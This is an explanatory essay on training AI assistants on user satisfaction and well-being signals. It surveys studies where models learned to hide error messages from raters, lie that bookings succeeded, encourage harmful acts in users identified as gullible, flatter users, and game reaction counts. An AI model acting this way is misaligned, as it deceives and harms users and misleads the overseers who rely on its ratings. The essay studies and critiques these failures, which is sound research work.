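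Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. A plausible way of coding the answers as numbers could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and about 60% could be reversed by some coding that kept the answers in order. Results with very strong statistical support mostly kept their direction, while barely significant ones often didn't. Comparisons of effect sizes changed easily with the coding, so a study might reliably show that both unemployment and low income make people less satisfied, yet give little indication of how much income would make up for losing a job.

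They also tested Bond's worry about broad categories by offering a continuous scale alongside the usual one, and the estimates were almost identical. Other researchers compare medians because recoding the answers can't change their order, though a median doesn't reflect how badly off the unhappiest people are. A newer proposal uses response times, since people tend to answer faster when their feelings lie far from the border between two answers.

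Bond and Lang seem right that the answers alone don't determine the spacing between points on the scale. The slider experiment provides some of that missing information and makes the most extreme recodings hard to believe. A designer can therefore treat a large, consistent difference between two versions as probably real, but would need much more evidence to claim that one improvement was twice as big as another.

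### What a sound measure would need

A sound measure should be **stable** when nothing relevant has changed. Random error matters fairly little when a company compares two versions of a product, because it averages out over many ratings. If a single rating is typically off by one point, the average of 10,000 independent ratings is typically off by 0.01. Random error is more serious for an assistant that adapts to one person, because the assistant might change its manner after one bad-tempered reply.

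A measure should also **agree with measures that have different weaknesses**. Paid annotators and language models both read only the transcript, so they can agree with each other and still miss a user who is quietly disappointed. Users' own reports or later behavior provide a better comparison. Nam and colleagues compared the developers' tone over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, though people may have other reasons to keep using a tool at work.

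Scores should be **comparable between people**, but some people rate more generously than others. When the aim is to compare two versions of an assistant, assigning people to them at random solves much of this problem, because two large groups will contain about the same mix of generous and harsh raters. The method fails if the version itself changes how people rate, for instance because a better assistant raises their expectations. It also doesn't help a designer decide whose needs to serve first, since some people in need complain little, like the widows in Sen's example.

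Finally, a measure should **stay accurate even when a system is trained to raise it**. With most of these instruments, a system can raise the score without satisfying anyone more.

| Measure | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons | Make answers sound more impressive than they are |
| Share of thumbs up | Ask for a click only after things have gone well |
| Session length | Leave the answer unfinished, or make the next item harder to resist |
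| Facial expression | Tell a joke |
| Tone of the user's messages | Prompt the user to say thanks |
| Life satisfaction | Choose whom to survey |

A chat assistant would find it hard to change life satisfaction scores through tricks, as long as someone else chooses who is surveyed, but it would also find it hard to change them by being helpful. Suppose answers on the 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a better assistant raises the average by 0.02. An experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change.

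None of these requirements covers satisfaction that rests on a mistake. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be happy with a subtly wrong answer, so someone also has to check the code.

Designers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training, for example by surveying a random sample of users and never giving the learner the results. This protection weakens if they repeatedly use the survey to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the survey's typical error is 0.1 points. The version with the highest score will appear to be about 0.19 points better than average by chance.

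## What happens when systems are trained on measured satisfaction

Picking the version with the highest survey score rewards errors that happen to raise the score, as well as quality. Training on a satisfaction score repeats this selection many times among individual answers, and the model learns to write more answers like the ones that scored highest.

### Choosing by a flawed score

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent, vary by the same amount and follow bell curves centred on zero. If an answer scores 3, its expected quality is only 1.5. Nothing but the names distinguishes quality from error in this set-up, so on average each must account for half the score. In general,

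expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is only a quarter of the score.

Suppose a designer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The values in this table are in standard deviations of quality.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if the score had no error |
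|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A flawed score is still worth using here because the designer always gets about 71% of the improvement a perfect score would give, even though they overrate the winner more as the search widens.

But real errors may not follow a bell curve. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as a confident tone on a point the rater can't check, that adds 10 to the score and nothing to the quality. The trick will rarely appear among four answers, but it will appear about ten times among 10,000, and those ten will outscore all the others. The designer then gets the best of about ten answers instead of the best of 10,000, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.1 instead of 2.7.

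Training goes further than searching because it changes what the model writes next time. If each round of training triples the odds that an answer contains the trick, its share rises from 0.1% to 42% after six rounds and 98% after ten. Hiring more raters won't help if they all fall for the trick, because the model can now cause the same mistake repeatedly, so their mistakes no longer average out.

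### What the rater cannot see

A model can exploit a rater most easily in the parts of its work that the rater doesn't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. A rater who finds no message about a package can't tell whether the assistant failed and hid the failure or never tried to install it.

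An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −6, a hidden failure −8 because somebody will have to hunt for the fault, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is then worth 2 on average, and installing with the errors hidden is worth 1. But suppose a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that nothing was tried. The rater then values silence at 0.25 × (−8) = −2, so hiding the errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. A reward model trained on such ratings will favour hiding errors. The rater will prefer the open installation only if they think the chance of a hidden failure is above 75%.

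Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose that what happened fully determines what raters see, and that the behaviour that looks best to them is not the best. The system trained on their ratings then looks better than the ideal system but is worse. This is possible only if raters overestimate the trained system more than they would the ideal one, underestimate it less, or both.

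The paper calls the first of these *deceptive inflation*. Training that favours whatever looks good is enough to produce it, even without any intention to deceive. The second is *overjustification*, in which the system puts too much effort into showing that its work is good. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and uses all of it to go through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Sceptical raters therefore don't solve the problem, because if they distrust silence too much, the software assistant learns to fill the log with detail that nobody wants to read.

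In four small simulated tests, the usual method never found the best behaviour. A method that accounted for what the raters saw and believed found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the ratings contained too little information about the drawbacks of hiding them.

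### Training on simulated users

These results describe the behaviour that training favours, which a real learning algorithm might not find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst conversations. They wrote the simulated users so that harmful answers could earn a thumbs-up.

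| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge | Encouragement | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about the error | Say the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
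| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The model showed almost no harmful behaviour at the start, apart from some bad advice in the third situation. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with models from another family, Gemma 2, including one more than three times as large.

Most people would disapprove of a chatbot encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The rest approved of sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. So few are enough because a model gets higher ratings by telling the two groups apart. Suppose each user gives +1 for the answer they like and −1 for the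 other. A model that gives everybody sound advice averages 0.96, while one that gives each group the answer it likes averages 1.00. Training favors the higher average, and ratings from the other 98% of users don't counteract this because the answers they get stay the same.

In these conversations, the background text described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But the result also held when the researchers left that description out.

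A developer could easily miss such a model, because its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed. With 2% of users gameable, they didn't change at all. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also had a second AI remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and turned to another kind of deception, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

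The experiment shows that a training method can find gameable users without being designed to look for them. It doesn't show how many real users are gameable, since the researchers invented the users and concede that the third situation is unrealistic.

Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, and the models had no information about individual raters. A chat assistant often has a lot of information about the user rating it, so misleading that user could be easier.

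### Meta and the "Love" reaction

Meta has trained a chatbot on a real satisfaction signal and tested the result on its users. Meta AI users can give a message a heart, called a "Love" reaction, and about one message in a thousand receives one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The corresponding figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and a higher share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds.

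The researchers trained a model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. All three were also trained on separate scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). Users got one version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
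|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the last row. The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions.

The goodbyes are an example of a trick that a model can use at any time. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one in the training data. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye and repeated it after each further message.

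But the goodbyes can't explain most of the increase. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as other messages, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% Meta observed. The researchers think the main change was in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Someone who wants company may be better off with a warmer chatbot, so part of the increase could reflect a real benefit to users.

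Before this training, the heart predictor had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on it directly, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But it predicts clicks, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues recommend using it to block bad releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because alone it would mostly reward a positive tone.

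The link with returning users is also weaker support than it seems. People who already like a chatbot may both give it hearts and come back. If so, getting more hearts wouldn't bring more users back. The live test could have checked this, but the results Han and colleagues report from it concern hearts, and they list retention as a signal to explore later.

### The GPT-4o update

Meta could see the trade-off because it varied one weight and kept the rest fixed. But the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

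This can happen suddenly. Suppose the main signal takes 0.20 points off an answer for flattery. The thumbs clicks add 0.15 for flattery, and a second change adds 0.10. With either change alone, a flattering answer still loses points, so the model avoids flattery. With both, it gains 0.05, so training pushes the model towards flattery wherever this holds.

A few expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, so it sided with the users who had liked the model in a small trial and released it. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and then began restoring the old version.

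The trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs clicks, which it had just added to the training. A model trained to win clicks will do well on a test that counts them. The testers' doubts came from a different source, so they were more informative than their small number would suggest.

OpenAI said in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a comment that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces. He called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful. Its explanation of the failure is an early assessment that no published experiment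 supports. Meta's test is therefore better evidence of what training on clicks does to a chatbot, though the GPT-4o case better shows that a company can release the resulting model.

### How people rate answers that mislead them

Neither company's account shows whether flattered users were worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this among people who asked for advice about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

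The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. The models tested, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, date from 2025 or earlier, so the assistants of late 2026 may do better or worse.

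Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. Afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7, those with the endorsing AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

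The effects on people's judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented disputes. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants liked the advice more when told it came from a person instead of an AI, but endorsement affected them just as strongly. Many described the endorsing AI as objective or fair.

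The size of the harm is hard to estimate. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They had no neutral condition because readers tended to take neutral answers as support. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The invented disputes avoid this problem because a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to a stated willingness to return after one conversation.

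In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to answers that left them less willing to make up with someone. For a designer who trains on ratings, the direction of this effect matters more than its size. The researchers didn't train a model on those ratings, but doing so would reward the model for endorsing whatever its users had done.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. The study used a Claude model to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind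 made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Distortion most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. It seldom came from the assistant making something up.

The researchers also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Some transcripts also showed that harm had followed. Users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had made a decision or moral judgement at odds with their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, for instance after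 sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written.

This evidence is only suggestive, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The people who rate are also an unusual group. The check on the Claude model's judgements was lenient. More than 95% were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but a classifier that always answered "mild" would be too, except in severe cases.

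A further test in the same paper is more encouraging. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of answer, drew 32 replies to each, and chose among them with a reward model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the reward model had shared the preference for risky replies that the thumbs clicks suggest, picking the best from a larger set should have raised the share of risky ones. The share stayed about the same. Ordinary training with such a reward model may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it doesn't remove it either.

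### Where satisfaction follows quality

The users who regretted sending Claude's messages gave low ratings after seeing how things turned out, so people may judge well enough once they know the result. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticise training on immediate approval but accept that it works well when people can judge success at once, such as whether an answer followed instructions or a program runs. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, and diverged widely only with heavier training on hearts.

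Zhu and colleagues trained a model on a welfare formula instead of users' own judgments. In a small direct test, three annotators rated 60 answers for satisfaction (three models' answers to 20 questions). The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the welfare score used in training.

The results for mathematics show how loose the connection can be even so. Anyone with enough time can check an answer in mathematics.

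| Model | Correct answers on the full mathematics test | Satisfaction on sampled questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17% | 3.70 |
| After imitating good answers | 30% | 3.75 |
| After training on the welfare score | 50% | 4.05 |

Satisfaction rose with accuracy, but only by about a third of a point on a five-point scale while accuracy nearly tripled. Annotators gave 3.70 to a model that got five out of six problems wrong on the full test. The questions sampled for rating may have been easier, and there were so few that the ratings are rough. Still, it seems that people don't always check answers they could check. A designer who relies on users to catch mistakes should make checking easy, for example by running the program or showing the booking confirmation.

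Quality is harder to define in conversation. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after a few days, but the version it restored stayed in use for months, and many users mourned it when GPT-5 replaced it later in 2025. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. They blame the practice of giving every user the same compliant assistant, whatever role that user wants it to play.

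These protests deserve more weight than thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because someone who asks for a product back after losing it has had time to think, while a click can be impulsive. For people who wanted companionship, warmth was part of what made the product good, and a developer that dismissed this as a craving for flattery would be assuming that it knew better than its users. But the protesters were self-selected, as are the people who click, and their protests don't show whether they missed a kind listener or missed hearing that their plans were brilliant.

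## Later judgement and long-term well-being as targets

The regretful Claude users suggest that people may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. A designer can ask for ratings at that point or, more ambitiously, reward an assistant for how well people's lives go over weeks or months.

### Rating advice in hindsight

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three sets on offer has it. A chatbot that admits this disappoints the customer, while one that says set A has 8K pleases the customer until the television arrives without it.

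Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to raters having to predict outcomes. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is guessing how well it will work, and the chatbot has supplied much of the information behind that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising people's expectations. Their remedy, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

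1. A user with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the user can't.
2. The user buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates what happens next, for instance that the television turns out to lack 8K.
4. A rater who knows the outcomes compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
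5. A standard algorithm trains the chatbot on many of these choices.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose honesty leads to no purchase, worth 0, and the lie leads to a useless purchase that the customer expects to be worth 0.8 but that is actually worth −1. Immediate ratings favour the lie by 0.8 to 0. If the world model wrongly predicts one time in five that the set has 8K, the lie scores 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.64 on average, which is still worse than honesty. The world model would have to be wrong more than 55% of the time for the lie to score higher.

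This works only if the chatbot can't influence the world model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, because the chatbot's sales talk might skew its predictions.

For training, they used a large language model in place of human raters and collected 10,000 comparisons for each task. They scored the results by what the customer actually got. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have done scores 0.67. These are the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task:

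| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, even though nearly all of them were delighted with the service.

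Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. The researchers had assigned the requirements and nobody was spending their own money, but these conditions seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

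Shopping is a favourable case for hindsight ratings, because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues prove that these ratings approach those of an ideal rater as the simulated period gets longer, but that can take a long time. With one step per day and a discount factor γ, the days after day N can contribute up to γ^(N+1) of the possible total value. With γ = 0.99, a month of hindsight can miss up to 73% of that total, and the limit doesn't fall below 5% until about day 300. For advice about a marriage, a language model would have to simulate about ten months of it, which few people would trust it to do. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough where causes and effects are complex and slow.

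The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes BITE, a browser-based system that asks people to judge an AI's answer when they get it, then asks again when it detects later browser activity that follows from the answer. Users control how much of their browsing they share. People's trust had changed by the follow-up, mostly for the worse. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045), but trust moved in the same direction as in the shopping experiment.

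### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want to extend later judgement to relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for work such as coding and summarizing.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be right each time. Over several weeks, though, such answers can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of single replies would not reflect that delay.

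Anderson and colleagues argue that training on approval already settles questions that developers ought to decide openly, including when to judge the assistant and whose interests count. At present, users judge the assistant at the end of a turn. Anderson and colleagues would instead follow up days or weeks later and ask users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Because an assistant that satisfies its user may still harm the user's partner or spread false beliefs, they would also add limits on harm to others. They would also check whether some groups of users get more flattery or more criticism than others.

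They suggest that users choose how the assistant behaves towards them by giving it a role. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with the user, and a *coach* challenges the user when it matters. In the example of the unanswered messages, a concierge might draft another one, a collaborator might go through what the silence could mean, and a coach might point out that this is the fifth time the user has asked. Whenever the assistant pushes back, it would briefly explain why, referring to goals the user has stated. The user could always overrule it or change its role.

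Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, agree that immediate satisfaction is a poor guide, but they define the problem more broadly. They review research on thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. In each area, they compare the immediate benefits of AI with the possible harms of repeated use. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually declined.

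The two papers imply different judgements in some ordinary cases. If a programmer asks for working code and gets it, Anderson and colleagues would count that as a success. Denton and colleagues would also ask whether the programmer is losing the ability to check such code. That seems a fair question about a student or a professional, but a less useful one about someone who needs a single script and has never wanted to learn programming.

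Denton and colleagues also draw a warning from recommendation feeds. The designers of these feeds realized that clicks were misleading and turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users stayed with the platform. Measuring over a longer period doesn't help much if the measure is still engagement.

### What happened to people over time

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60% in the hobby group. They were as willing to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

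Their well-being was no better than the hobby group's. They felt slightly worse straight after the conversation, and the difference had almost gone by the follow-up. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user made people a little more likely to follow its advice and slightly improved their well-being, but not beyond that of the hobby group. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results can't be used to compare AI advice with no conversation at all.

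One chat may also be too little to change anyone's life. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it behave more or less like a friend. On a 100-point scale, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer who collected ratings from only first sessions would overestimate the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold.

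Yet people became more attached to the friendly versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future. Across all versions, 23% of people wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one extra person showed this pattern.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with one that stayed neutral, over three weeks of conversations every other day. People felt better after talking to the affirming one. They also became less satisfied with their interactions with other people, although they spent as much time with others as before. The researchers think a chatbot that always seems to understand makes friends and family look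 worse by comparison. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results for students given Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Over six weeks, users' mood and sense of belonging improved relative to students on a waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app and a third holds shares in it. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so part of the benefit may come from app users expecting to feel better.

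| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Difference at the end, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Well-being −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), on the study's own combined score |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friendly or distant chatbot | Emotional health 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05), social health 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
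| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Affirming or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social interactions −0.20 |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | App or waiting list | Positive mood +0.33 |

The app's designers built it to improve well-being and encouraged people to do things with others, which may be why it did better than general chatbots. But the trials used different comparisons and measures, so we can't tell from the table whether that is the reason. The drop in social satisfaction comes from a measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had labelled exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

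### How many people it takes

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be invisible in any one person's life, but it could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Detecting it takes a large experiment. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. To compare two equal groups, they then need

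people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, while an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300. When the effect is ten times smaller, the experiment has to be a hundred times larger.

Real studies often need more people than the formula suggests. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect effects of 0.3, for which the formula gives 175 people per group. They planned for 380 per group because they wanted at least 90% power and a stricter test to allow for the number of outcomes they measured. In total, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others had one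 that knew nothing about them. Whichever version people had, their sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its usefulness changed over the week mainly because they were getting used to it. A company that had only compared its users' answers on Monday and Friday might have credited its memory feature with these changes.

Asking people about their well-being before an experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation between people was there already. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study that followed users of companion chatbots, earlier well-being predicted later well-being with a coefficient of about 0.74. If we treat that as a correlation, adjusting for earlier well-being removes 55% of the variance and cuts the required sample from 6,300 people per group to about 2,800. That is still far more than most researchers can manage. Fang,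 Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment with 981 people in total. If they had compared only the final scores of two equal halves, they could have reliably detected only effects above about 0.18 standard deviations.

Companies have plenty of records of what their users do, but without random assignment, those records alone can't show whether AI companions make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to them. *Living with AI Companions* links sustained companionship to lower well-being. Yet among people who kept using their chatbot, heavier use at the start barely predicted later well-being once the study accounted for their initial well-being (−0.02, with a range of −0.13 to 0.09).

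### Which reply made the difference?

Suppose a company runs the large experiment and finds that a new version of its assistant raises well-being by 0.05. The company has needed 12,600 participants to get one fairly reliable comparison between two versions. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot on a single shopping task.

The company also doesn't know what the new version did right. If each person had 100 conversations with ten replies each, the effect is spread over 1,000 replies, and the average reply contributed 0.00005 standard deviations. An experiment to detect the effect of one such reply would need about 6.3 billion people in each group. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. It exists in every game with a late result, but a program can play a game millions of times, while the company can't repeat a user's year with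 different replies.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this problem. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view, or comforting the user without endorsing what they did. Researchers would first have to check that replies with these features leave people better off.

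A second method trains a model to predict how an unfinished conversation will turn out. Suppose the model gives a user a 40% chance of having no regrets. The estimate rises to 55% after one reply and falls to 50% after the next, so the first reply earns 15 points and the second loses 5. These are changes in potential, so if the designer adds them to the real outcome by Ng and colleagues' formula, prediction errors may slow learning but won't change which behaviour is best. If the designer stops collecting real outcomes and trains on the predictions alone, the predictor is another reward model, and the assistant will learn to exploit its errors.

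The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret. The company then doesn't have to divide the credit among individual replies, but it has to follow up with a great many people.

Testing is much easier than training. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run an experiment with 12,600 volunteers before each major release to learn whether the new version leaves people worse off. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

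### Does anyone have the right to decide what is good for a user?

A coach that withholds reassurance seems to be putting its own idea of what is good for the user above what the user asked for. Anderson and colleagues reply that the user chose the coach, can see its reasons and can dismiss it. They add that an assistant trained on approval also steers people, without telling them. They concede that default settings and labels influence what people choose, and want outsiders to audit these.

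This answers most of the charge of paternalism, but many people may not choose the coach. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the affirming chatbot even after trying the others. If only people who welcome criticism turn on the coach, the mode will miss many of those who would gain most from it. A company could make it the default, but then the charge of paternalism would fully apply again. It may be better to let people set limits for themselves in advance, as Alice did with fast food.

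Privacy is a more practical worry, because finding out whether advice about a marriage worked means asking about the marriage. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and could become an excuse for surveillance, so they want them to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how. These limits allow testing on volunteers but not training on data about everyone's later life. The paper also suggests a coach that watches for lost sleep or growing distress, which would need a good deal of sensitive information even if nobody trained on it.

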